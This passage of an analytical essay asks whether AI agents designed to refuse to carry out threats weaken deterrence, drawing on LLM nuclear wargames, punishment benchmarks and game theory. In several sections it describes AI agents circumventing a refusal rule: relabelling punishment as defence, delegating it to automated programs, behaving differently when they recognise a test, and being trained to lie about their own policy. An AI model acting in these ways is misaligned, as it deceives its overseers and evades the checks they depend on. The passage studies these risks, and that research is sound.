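Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then showed it. Its opponents often rated it highly credible, meaning that they trusted it to hold back, and Payne concludes that this invited them to escalate. In one game, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 was undermining its own deterrent threats by repeatedly de-escalating. Payne says GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear forces in these games but gained nothing from them, because its opponents did not expect it to use them. That is evidence against existential deterrence,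 at least between these models. Lewis thought the Soviet leaders were easy to deter because they were cowards, as he thought the Americans were too. But Payne suggests that language models may lack the fear that held leaders back in the Cuban missile crisis.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with deadlines. Payne scored the options on a scale that ends at 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and recorded the highest level each model reached in each game. GPT-5.2's median was 175 in open-ended games, the level for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in games with deadlines, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", made a limited nuclear strike and beat Claude. In another game, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of several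 nuclear strikes on the 19th, while Gemini was still predicting a conventional attack.

GPT-5.2's opponents had learned to expect restraint from its earlier behavior and were unprepared for the change. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made the model strongly reluctant to escalate, but that enough pressure could overcome this reluctance. He cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI.

Being known for restraint did no harm when both sides were restrained. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other's threats as highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh.

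Models that escalated did not reliably deter their opponents either. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included warnings and deployments as well as strikes. For actions at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike, the rate was 18% in the paper's main text and 14% in its appendix. Payne notes that the few successes came from models that had already shown they would follow through.

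His figures for explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") give less support to that conclusion. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's 241 threats and 29% of Claude's 34. These rates are similar even though GPT-5.2 often failed to back its threats with action and Claude usually did. If GPT-5.2 lost games because of its restraint, these figures don't show that the restraint made its individual threats less effective.

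### How far the simulation applies to refusing agents

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that he could not separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios. GPT-5.2's record without deadlines comes from only four games. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines included a feared first strike and a threat to overthrow the government. The instructions for the overthrow scenario included the words "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 might have escalated in those scenarios even without a deadline.

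Accidents also complicate the results. In 18 of the 21 games, the simulation replaced at least one nuclear-level action with a more escalatory one and told only the side that had chosen it. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises Payne for describing the model as willing to go that far, although he reports the accidents himself. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, so some of the beliefs that drove these games were based on actions no model had chosen.

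The scoring rule is a bigger problem for measuring how much deterrent power restraint gives up. The more escalatory side gains territory, so a restrained model loses territory even if its opponent misjudges how it would respond. Its defeats therefore reflect both weak deterrence and a penalty built into the game.

The de-escalation rates are also hard to interpret because Payne doesn't compare them with how often opponents would have de-escalated anyway, and because every game begins with a crisis in which one side is already pressing for advantage. Zagare makes a similar complaint about research on states, much of which examines only crises in which deterrence has already failed once. Neither the games nor this research would include attacks that a threat prevented from starting.

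In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. They expected escalation because of Payne's results and earlier work. The players did stage nuclear demonstrations, but at first they avoided war over several turns. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, argues that pitting models against each other in abstract scenarios offers limited insight into how real conflicts escalate.

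GPT-5.2's restraint also differed from refusal, because nobody had built it to refuse and it abandoned its restraint when it was about to lose. In the open-ended games, it held back from the start and at many levels, and didn't make conventional moves that might have stopped its opponent's advance. An agent built to refuse could have made those moves, so the four defeats may overstate what such an agent would lose.

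The victories under deadlines are mixed evidence of how much deterrent power refusal gives up. An agent that reliably refused could not have turned to punishment at the last moment, but some of GPT-5.2's strikes targeted forces in the disputed territory, which a designer might class as defence. In one standoff, Claude was close to victory on the 11th of 12 turns when GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities. The threat won GPT-5.2 the game without having to be carried out.

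## Whether opponents can tell that an agent will refuse

In the running example, a refusing agent loses deterrent power only when challengers are more than 89% sure that nobody will punish them, so its losses depend on what they can find out about it. They may be able to read its developer's published rules, inspect the model, test it, or study how it and its copies have behaved before.

### What each kind of evidence can show

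Some developers publish a model specification, a document that sets out how they intend a model to behave. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into these documents as one way for the United States to convince rivals that it would not use advanced AI to destroy them. Even if a specification doesn't mention threats, a challenger may be able to tell from it that the model will refuse to carry them out. For example, if it forbids the model to help kill large numbers of people under any circumstances, a challenger can infer that the model won't carry out countervalue punishment. But a specification is evidence only of what the developer intends. Training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, and the developer can change the rules later.

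A challenger also has to consider why the developer published the rule. Every defender in the threat game wants to seem willing to punish, so challengers learn little from a promise to punish. Admitting that an agent will refuse weakens deterrence, which makes the admission easier to believe. It is less convincing from a company that wants to look harmless to customers and regulators.

A challenger with access to the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, can run private tests as often as it likes, but it can't be sure that the agent it will face runs on the same weights. Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse requests, so a developer would have to show that nobody has altered the model since the inspection. Rivals would also need to rule out capable systems they don't know about, which might mean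 tracking large amounts of computing power across a country.

Simulated crises provide more direct evidence. A single punishment shows that an agent does not always refuse. No number of refusals proves that it always will, but a challenger only needs to be fairly confident that the chance of punishment is below the 11% threshold. An agent that punished one attack in nine would have less than a 5% chance of refusing 26 times in a row, so 26 straight refusals are fairly strong evidence that the chance is lower than that. If punishment left the challenger at −400 instead of −40, it would need 242 straight refusals. A few hundred simulations are easy to run but hard to make realistic. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Even long observation can mislead, as GPT-5.2's opponents in Payne's games misjudged it after watching it hold back for many turns.

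Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and might one day show whether an agent would refuse to carry out a threat without anyone having to stage a crisis. The Effective Altruism Foundation expects an agent's credibility to depend on how well others can interpret it. It also asks whether agents that are becoming harder to interpret would rush to make commitments while observers can still check them. In February 2026, Patell and Guest wrote that the technology for verifying that an AI system lacks a particular capability or tendency was at a relatively early stage. For now, a developer's own staff are much more likely than a challenger to learn through interpretability research that an agent will refuse.

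An agent's record can quickly reveal that it will refuse. Suppose a challenger thinks an agent is equally likely to be a refuser or a punisher, and that even punishers fail to respond to one attack in five, because they can't identify the attacker or their owner stops them. The challenger then puts the chance of punishment at 40%. After one unpunished attack, its estimate falls to about 13%, which is still enough to deter the challenger. After a second, it falls to about 3%. The two attacks could be on different copies of the model.

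An agent's track record loses its value when the developer releases a new version. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem with governments, whose intentions can change with their personnel and power, so past restraint is weak evidence of how they would act with an overwhelming advantage. Outsiders can at least see a change of government, but they may not notice that a developer has retrained a model.

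### How accurate a test has to be

All this evidence can be treated as one test that labels each agent "refuser" or "punisher". Suppose that half of all agents refuse, and that the test is right with probability a, whichever kind of agent it examines. Among agents labelled "refuser", a share a will refuse and the remaining 1 − a will punish. Attacking one of them is worthwhile if

1 − a < 1/9, or a > 8/9

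so the test must be more than about 89% accurate. Challengers leave agents labelled "punisher" alone, because at least half of those really do punish. The table shows what happens if challengers test 1,000 agents, 500 of each kind, and attack whenever it pays.

| Accuracy of the test | Chance that a labelled refuser punishes | Attacks | Punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 88% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
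| 90% | 10% | 500 | 50 |
| 95% | 5% | 500 | 25 |
| 99% | 1% | 500 | 5 |
| 100% | 0% | 500 | 0 |

A test with 88% accuracy changes nothing. At 90%, challengers attack all 500 agents labelled "refuser", including 50 mislabelled punishers, which retaliate. The challengers gain 250 in total (450 × 5 − 50 × 40), while the defenders lose 5,100 and bystanders lose 5,000. Without the test, nobody would have lost anything. Once a test is accurate enough for challengers to act on, further accuracy reduces the number of punishments, so bystanders lose most just above that threshold. The refusers' owners lose most when the test is perfect, because challengers then identify and attack every refuser.

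The required accuracy also depends on how common refusers are. If their share of the population is s, attacking a labelled refuser pays when

a / (1 − a) > 8(1 − s) / s

If only 10% of agents refuse, the test must be about 98.6% accurate to ensure that at most one in nine agents labelled "refuser" is actually a punisher. If 80% refuse, 67% accuracy is enough.

If 90% of agents refuse, challengers without a test attack every agent, and a test reduces the damage. A test that is 80% accurate labels 260 of 1,000 agents "punisher". Only 80 of these are punishers, but that is enough to deter challengers from attacking any of the 260. Attacks fall from 1,000 to 740 and punishments from 100 to 20.

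Challengers can also combine weak tests. If half of all agents refuse and a test is 80% accurate, an agent that the test identifies as a refuser still has a 20% chance of punishing. A second "refuser" result from an independent, equally accurate test lowers that chance to about 6%. Tests of the same model are rarely independent, though, because whatever causes an error in one may cause the same error in the other.

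### Programs that read each other

In the program games mentioned earlier, players can read each other's programs in full. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) bases these games on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Its simplest example is the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

He shows that, in any game, a set of programs can produce any outcome that gives each player at least its "threat point", the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it. No player can gain by changing only its own program. Each program checks whether the other players have submitted the agreed programs, and if one has not, the rest play whatever holds that player to its threat point. The arrangement is stable because every program would punish a player who deviated, though none has to while everyone submits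 the agreed program. In the running example, a defender's program that punishes any attack holds the challenger to 0, while one that refuses to punish lets the challenger take 5.

Comparing programs line by line is a crude test, because two programs that behave identically can fail it over a trivial difference in wording. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents' programs instead of comparing the text. Running a program is closer to how people examine AI models, since a list of weights is much harder to interpret than ordinary code.

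A challenger who reads an agent's program perfectly still can't be sure what action will follow, because, as Tennenholtz notes, the computer that runs the programs need not be what carries out the chosen actions. Even if the agent is verified to refuse, its owner may retaliate in person or through a second agent. The challenger knows that this agent won't punish, but still has to estimate whether anyone else will.

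The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests that zero-knowledge proofs may help with verification. These proofs show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and researchers have extended them to physical objects. They might let an owner show that a device runs an approved program without disclosing the program. Proving that the owner has no other device would be much harder.

### When observation is slightly unreliable

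Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight errors in observation eliminate the advantage of committing first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested his argument with the following game. The names of the moves are added here, and payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower yields | Follower competes |
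|---|---|---|
| Leader is tough | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is mild | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by yielding to a tough leader and competing with a mild one. If the follower can see the leader's move, the leader chooses to be tough and gets 4.80 instead of 3.20.

Suppose the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time. If it is certain that the leader was tough, it will treat any sign of mildness as an error and yield anyway. But the leader can then switch to being mild and collect 6.40, so the follower's certainty was unjustified. If neither player randomizes, the only stable outcome is that the leader is mild and the follower competes, the same as if the follower saw nothing.

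Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ignoring randomised choices. If players may randomise, Bagwell's game has another equilibrium close to the original one. In Huck and Müller's version with 1% errors, the leader is tough 99% of the time. The follower always yields when it sees toughness and yields about half the time when it sees mildness. The leader keeps nearly all of its advantage.

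Huck and Müller's participants behaved much more as van Damme and Hurkens predicted. With 1% errors, 13 of 20 leaders were tough in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% errors, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate session of ten rounds, 9 of 11 leaders were tough at the end. Followers mostly treated the signal as accurate, and the leaders learned to expect this.

A designer choosing between a punishing and a refusing agent is in much the same position as the leader. If challengers are confident that everyone builds punishing agents, they will dismiss a test result of "refuser" as an error. A designer can then build a refusing agent without attracting more attacks, and saves 2 whenever someone attacks anyway. If many designers do this, the challengers' confidence is no longer justified. With a test that is 99% accurate, refusers can make up about 7.5% of the population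 before attacking agents labelled "refuser" becomes worthwhile. A few owners can therefore rely on other owners' punishing agents to protect them, but only a few. (If nobody ever attacked, there would be nothing to save, and this temptation would disappear.)

Inspection is also costly, and *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader destroys the value of commitment when everyone is fully rational, because a follower who is sure what it will find won't pay to look. Commitment regains its value if players make some mistakes. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that commitment can also keep its full value when the follower chooses how much to spend on a more precise signal. So theory doesn't settle how much deterrence survives imperfect inspection, but Huck and Müller's experiment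 suggests that most of it could.

### Whether people find automated threats more believable

Challengers may also have expectations about machines before they see evidence about a particular one. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, ran three survey experiments in Britain on whether people find a nuclear threat more believable when a machine would carry it out. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version, Vladimir Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO response.

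The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public in 2023, about 1,060 more in 2024, and 117 members of Parliament later that year. Each member of the public read either the ordinary threat or the automated one, while the MPs read both. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed.

| | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% in both) |
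| Opposition to crossing Russia's red line | Higher | No significant difference | Higher (support fell 9 points) |
| Believed chance of a launch by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The MPs were more willing to back down even though they didn't find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or may have thought that retreating from a machine would be easier to justify to voters.

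Myerson argues that deterrence depends on how much more likely punishment is after an attack than without one. In the first public sample, automation raised respondents' estimates of both chances by about the same amount, so by his measure it gave them no extra reason to hold back. But more of them opposed crossing the line, perhaps because they were reacting to the overall danger, which a country can't necessarily escape by backing down.

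Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. The experiments therefore don't show whether people would believe an unsupported claim. A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), explains why a government would struggle to prove one. It is very unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders dislike giving up control of such decisions, and a country that would benefit from having an automatic system has a reason to pretend it has one. But spies may confirm the claim, and a leader who makes a false one publicly risks a reputation for lying.

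None of the experiments included a machine built to refuse. The MPs' 39% suggests that a threat can seem likely enough to deter in the running example even when a person could still call it off. But that figure was for Putin, after years of nuclear threats and a costly war in Ukraine, and a company's purchasing agent would not inspire the same fear.

### Hiding a refusal or declaring it

Keeping an agent's planned refusal secret preserves the deterrent, but it may require the agent or its developer to deceive people. Being open about the refusal avoids that deception at the expense of whatever deterrence depended on opponents expecting the agent to punish them.

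A government can also keep secret whether its human commanders have orders to retaliate. Each British prime minister writes letters of last resort to the commanders of the submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles, with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. A prime minister could forbid retaliation without weakening deterrence, because adversaries cannot know the instructions.

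In September 2015, Jeremy Corbyn, the new leader of the opposition Labour Party, told the BBC that he would not use nuclear weapons if he became prime minister. He never became prime minister, so nobody learned how an adversary would have responded. If he had, an adversary could still have wondered whether he would change his mind in office or under attack. A developer that declared that its agent would refuse, and let outsiders verify this, would leave less doubt than a politician can.

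Every prime minister keeps the letters secret, so staying silent conceals the decision without anyone having to lie. AI developers have no such custom. Developers whose agents will carry out threats will want to prove it if they can, and challengers will then assume that developers who stay silent have built agents that refuse. Silence protects a refusing agent only while nobody can prove much about any agent, or if all developers agree to stay silent.

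Whether an AI agent will refuse is also harder to keep secret. A prime minister can decline to answer an interviewer, but anyone with access to a model can ask it in thousands of ways what it would do. To keep the secret, the developer would have to train the model to evade the question or lie. An agent that announces a punishment it will never inflict is already deceiving the target of its threat, and a developer that markets it as a punishing agent is deceiving its customers too. Training a model to lie about this might also make it less honest about other things.

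If it leaks that an agent was secretly designed to refuse, every copy loses its deterrent effect at once, perhaps during a crisis in which its owners were relying on it. The owners of an openly refusing agent know from the start that they can't rely on its threats, so they can invest in defences, allies and sanctions before a crisis. This is a practical argument for openness as well as a moral one, though it doesn't help an owner who has no other means of protection.

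A developer could try to keep both honesty and deterrence by announcing that 15% of its agents punish, without revealing which ones. Challengers who could not tell the agents apart would then put the chance of punishment at 15% and hold back. But if challengers had a test that was only 60% accurate, the chance of punishment among agents it labelled "refuser" would fall to about 10.5%, just below the threshold for deterrence, and challengers would attack those agents. The developer could instead say that the agent refuses but that its owner remains free to respond. This would be honest and preserve some doubt, provided that the owner really might act.

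### How restraint can be made believable

Some developers may want opponents to believe in their agent's restraint, because an opponent that fears destruction has a reason to attack first. Patell and Guest consider this danger in a scenario where the United States is about to gain an overwhelming advantage through AI and its rivals consider a preventive war. For them, restraint means not using the advantage to threaten a rival's survival. This differs from refusing to punish an attack, but both require an actor to convince others that it won't do something it could do.

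Public promises help a little because breaking them damages a state's reputation, but a state with overwhelming power may no longer care about its reputation. Spending money to show good intentions works poorly because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would spend the money too.

Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state recovers only by keeping its word. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. They acknowledge that deciding how many chips are enough would be hard, and that a powerful state might take them back by force.

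A deposit of this kind could also make a refusal to punish more believable, but only if the agent or its owner weighs losses against gains. The mildly spiteful defender described earlier gained 2.25 from punishing and lost 2, so forfeiting more than 0.25 would stop it. An agent that punishes no matter what it loses would ignore the deposit, although the deposit would give its owner a reason not to deploy it.

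Other mechanisms remove the option altogether. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, and systems that lock or destroy a country's own key assets if it strikes first. Both need sensors that neither side can fool, and a false alarm could be disastrous. A weapon that disables itself in certain places is simpler, since it only has to detect its own location. If those places were cities, this would build in a refusal to carry out one form of countervalue punishment.

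Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough in the near term, but that several together might be. Rivals need only enough reassurance to make preventive war unattractive. They may also doubt that the United States will gain such an advantage or would want to abuse it.

An active shield is restrained, but it can still punish an attack, so it isn't a refuser. Such restraint could make the earlier threat work. That threat failed because the challenger expected a 30% chance of punishment if it attacked and a 25% chance if it didn't. If the defender could prove that it would never strike first, the 25% would fall to zero and the 30% would be enough to deter. The developer of a refusing agent could therefore gain by proving that the agent never strikes first and saying nothing about what it does after an attack. But an inspection thorough enough to prove that the agent never strikes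 first might also reveal that it won't retaliate.

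## Whether present AI systems can be made to refuse reliably

A developer who wants an agent that refuses to carry out threats will probably start from a language model. Such a model already punishes in some situations but not others, because of what it learned from human writing and from training for other purposes. The developer has to find out how strong these tendencies are before trying to train them away.

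### What models do by default

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, tested whether models would give up points to punish unfairness toward someone else. In their game, one player divides 30 points with another, who has to accept. The split is either even or favours the divider, from 16:14 up to 20:10. An onlooker with 10 points then decides whether to give up a set number of them, between 0 and 9, to wipe out the divider's earnings. Each round has new, anonymous players, so punishing brings the onlooker no later benefit. The choice resembles the last move of the threat game in that respect.

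The researchers had 1,017 people play 60 rounds each. They set up the same number of agents on each of four models released between January 2024 and May 2025 (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1), and gave each agent the age, gender and personality scores of one human player. All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished half the time, o3-mini would punish 92% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 98%.

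People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as they had to give up more to punish. The models punished at about the same high rate whether the divider kept 16 points or 20. The models were generally less affected than people by how much they had to give up, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it had to give up more.

Some of this willingness came from asking the models to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were before they decided. Without these questions the models punished less, and for three of the four the difference was larger than it was for people. An owner who asks an agent how it feels about an attack may therefore make it more likely to retaliate, whether or not the ratings describe anything inside a model.

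*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, reports much less orderly punishment. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so the group gains from contributions, but each player does better by keeping its own tokens. After each round, players can anonymously remove 3 tokens from another player for every token they spend. Among people, this option raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Teo ran the game on six versions of the Qwen 2.5 model, ranging in size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Contributions fell slightly in all six, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

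The models often punished the wrong players. In the versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, players who contributed more received more punishment. The 3-billion version showed no pattern, and the largest leaned toward punishing low contributors. Teo also found almost no retaliation. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. But the punishment prompt he prints lists only each player's contribution that round, so the agents may not have known that anyone had punished them.

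These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Liu's agents judge one person whose unfairness is obvious, and they can only punish or accept, so they cannot punish the wrong person. Teo's agents have to work out which of three other players behaved badly and how many points to use to punish each. A model that has learned a simple rule to punish unfairness could apply it easily in Liu's game and badly in Teo's. Teo's models were also far smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and he didn't ask them about feelings. He warns that the targeting pattern was unstable and that his software counted unreadable answers as no punishment, so the models may have punished more than he recorded.

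Other models often punish in games like Teo's. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 openly available models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. For the median model, agents bought punishment in 97% of games. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never did, so they might look like natural refusing agents.

In another of Bin Tareaf's games, a player is offered part of 100 points and can reject the offer, leaving both players with nothing. Qwen3-14B rejected offers below about 25 points, which suggests that it would destroy value in response to a poor offer after all. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer. But it also accepted 10 points after Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting earned 40 points, which suggests that it wasn't responding to the payoffs. Two other models, Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5, rejected essentially every offer under the original rules, even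 though the offers went up to an even split.

Whether an agent punishes also depends on its alternatives. In the game described in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), players could either reward or punish each other. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while the ratio for the models was between 0 and 0.88. An experiment that offers only punishment or inaction may therefore overstate how readily an agent would punish if it could also take the attacker to court.

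### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

The punishments in these games are small fines. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on much more serious choices. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, added sentences that raised the pressure in some versions, and gave each model every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

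In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear weapons. The models recommended the nuclear option in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers. Both of those models are Chinese. Nearly all of these answers recommended a nuclear threat rather than nuclear use. No model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

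A model that often recommends threats but hardly ever recommends carrying them out looks like an agent that bluffs and would refuse to follow through. The benchmark cannot confirm this, because each scenario ends after a single answer, so no model had to decide whether to punish after its own threat had failed.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since the researchers shuffled the options each time and left some randomness in the models' answers. But a developer who has seen one restrained answer can't assume the next will be too.

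Consistency didn't guarantee restraint either. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, giving the same answer in all five runs on 72% of escalation prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. That rate covers all kinds of crises, not only those where a threat had failed. But if a refusing agent broke its rule that often, it would have about an 85% chance of carrying out at least one punishment over 100 independent failed threats.

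### Changing the prompt and the settings

Simple interventions can make a model less aggressive on average. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had one small model, Mistral-7B, play all eight countries in a 14-day simulation that began without a conflict. They ran the simulation ten times under each condition. They scored each action on a scale from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation.

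They first lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Separately, they kept the temperature at 1 and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. One addition summarised research on escalation. The other two told the model to write private notes before acting, one about balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking others and the other about ways to de-escalate.

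| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of escalation research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Private notes on goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Private notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard case because it had little safety training. They acknowledge that they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their other objectives. The interventions also slowed escalation but did not stop it. By the last day, the average escalation score had reached 11.1 with no intervention and 6.5 with the notes on de-escalation.

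Lowering the average number of nuclear actions is not enough for an agent that must refuse reliably. The unmodified model took 0.08 nuclear actions per country per simulation, or about six across all ten runs, and with the de-escalation notes it took none. That is an improvement, but if such actions occur independently, finding none among 80 simulated countries is compatible with a rate of almost 4% per country per simulation.

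Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely answer even more likely, which helps when that answer is restraint. If the most likely response to a failed threat is punishment, a lower temperature would make the model punish more reliably.

### Punishment under another name

Training a model to refuse could work better than prompting it, but the model would still have to recognise which acts the rule forbids. When GPT-5.2 chose its last-minute nuclear campaign in one of Payne's games, it described the strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". The description may have been sincere, and strikes on advancing forces can be defence. But an agent trained never to punish could learn to describe its punishments the same way, particularly if its training rewarded acceptable explanations.

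A rule that depends on what the act does, like the definition of destructive punishment given earlier, is harder to evade. But an agent could argue that destroying a city will prevent the next attack. The rule could therefore count an act as defence only if it physically stops or limits an attack, not if it works by frightening someone. A separate system could check this without seeing the agent's explanation, although it would need reliable facts about the attack.

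Teo's experiment includes a small test in which he called the same sanction a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or simply "points". He found no consistent effect on contributions. With the 14-billion-parameter model, players contributed about 10.7 tokens in the last round when the sanction was called a "punishment" and 5.9 when it was called "points", but the pattern differed at other model sizes. He doesn't report how often players imposed the sanction under each label, so a milder name might still make a model more willing to punish.

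### Orders, retraining and delegation

An owner who has just been attacked may tell the agent to strike back, and instructions and assigned roles can change a model's behaviour a great deal. When Bin Tareaf told agents that they were self-interested, two models that had almost always cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma stopped cooperating altogether. In the nuclear benchmark, telling models that the state's survival was at risk and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The country being advised had a larger effect, with models recommending a nuclear option in an average of 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

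*PAVE* (2026) describes an older experiment by Aher and colleagues, in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 re-enacted Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. The models obeyed an authority's instructions to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, as did many of Milgram's participants, who believed the shocks were real. But the researchers had asked the models to play human participants, so the result may show only that the models could predict how people behave.

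None of these experiments tested a model trained to refuse destructive punishment whatever its owner says. They show that untrained tendencies are easy to change. Fewer than 50 words made Mistral-7B less aggressive, which suggests that different words might have the opposite effect. Even an agent that ignores orders to punish relies on its owner for information. An owner could falsely report that the attack was still under way, and the agent might then destroy the supposed source in self-defence.

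The refusal also has to survive later training. Someone could deliberately tamper with the weights, but a developer could also weaken the refusal by accident while training the model to negotiate harder or to protect its owner's property.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) gives a rough idea of how this could happen. Four models played a series of games that ended with a public-goods game with punishment. After each earlier game, another model wrote strategic lessons, which were added to the next prompt. Agents that played the full series earned 27% less in the final game than agents that played only that game. Agents that played the same series but received bland lessons, such as "Consider your options carefully", earned more than either group.

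In a shorter series, one agent punished a player who had contributed 10 tokens when others had given 12 to 15, and justified this by citing earlier lessons about the value of immediate punishment. The researchers changed only the prompts, not the weights, so the experiment is an analogy for retraining. It shows how advice drawn from one situation can lead an agent to punish in another.

An agent could also get around a refusal by delegating the punishment in advance to a simple program. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) includes a plan of this kind, generated for an agent in a game about using resources. The agent warns for several turns that it will use 40 units every turn if anyone uses more than 8 in a turn, and a violation activates this policy permanently. Training the agent only to refuse when the moment to punish arrives would not prevent the punishment, because a program could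 follow the plan without any further decision from the agent.

A rule against setting up automatic punishment would close this gap, but it also has to cover requests to other agents. An agent should be able to report an attack to a court or an ally, even though the ally may respond with force, but not to hire another agent to destroy the attacker's city. An owner could still split the work among several agents so that each receives a harmless-looking task. Restricting which systems the agents can reach would help, because it doesn't depend on any of them recognising the whole plan.

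### A direct test of refusal

A test of refusal must let a model's threat fail while the model can still punish. Existing experiments tend to lack some part of this setup. Oesterheld and colleagues studied models that received threats rather than made them. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack, but the first attack ends the game, so the victim cannot respond. Payne's games include threats and responses, but attacks are part of a continuing war, so punishment is hard to separate from defence. No one seems to have published a test that isolates the decision whether to carry out a failed threat, although one may exist.

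It could use the threat game with the running example's payoffs:

1. The model plays the defender. It learns what each outcome would cost both sides and the bystanders, and announces that it will punish an attack.
2. A scripted challenger attacks anyway. The model learns that the attack is over and that it cannot recover its loss.
3. The model can do nothing, impose an ordinary sanction, punish destructively or propose something else. Destructive punishment requires a real command to a simulated system, so that describing a punishment doesn't count as carrying one out.
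4. The researchers record what the model announced, what it did and how it explained its choice.

Researchers need to record what models announce separately from what they do, because announcements don't reliably predict actions. In Payne's games, the models did what they had announced only about 70% of the time. It also matters whether models can propose something other than the listed options. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it in 19% of their answers.

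A model that holds back in this basic game is not necessarily a refusing agent. A forward-looking agent that cares only about its own side would also hold back, and so would a passive agent that never acts. Two further versions of the game can distinguish the three.

| Situation | Forward-looking agent | Punishing agent | Refusing agent | Passive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
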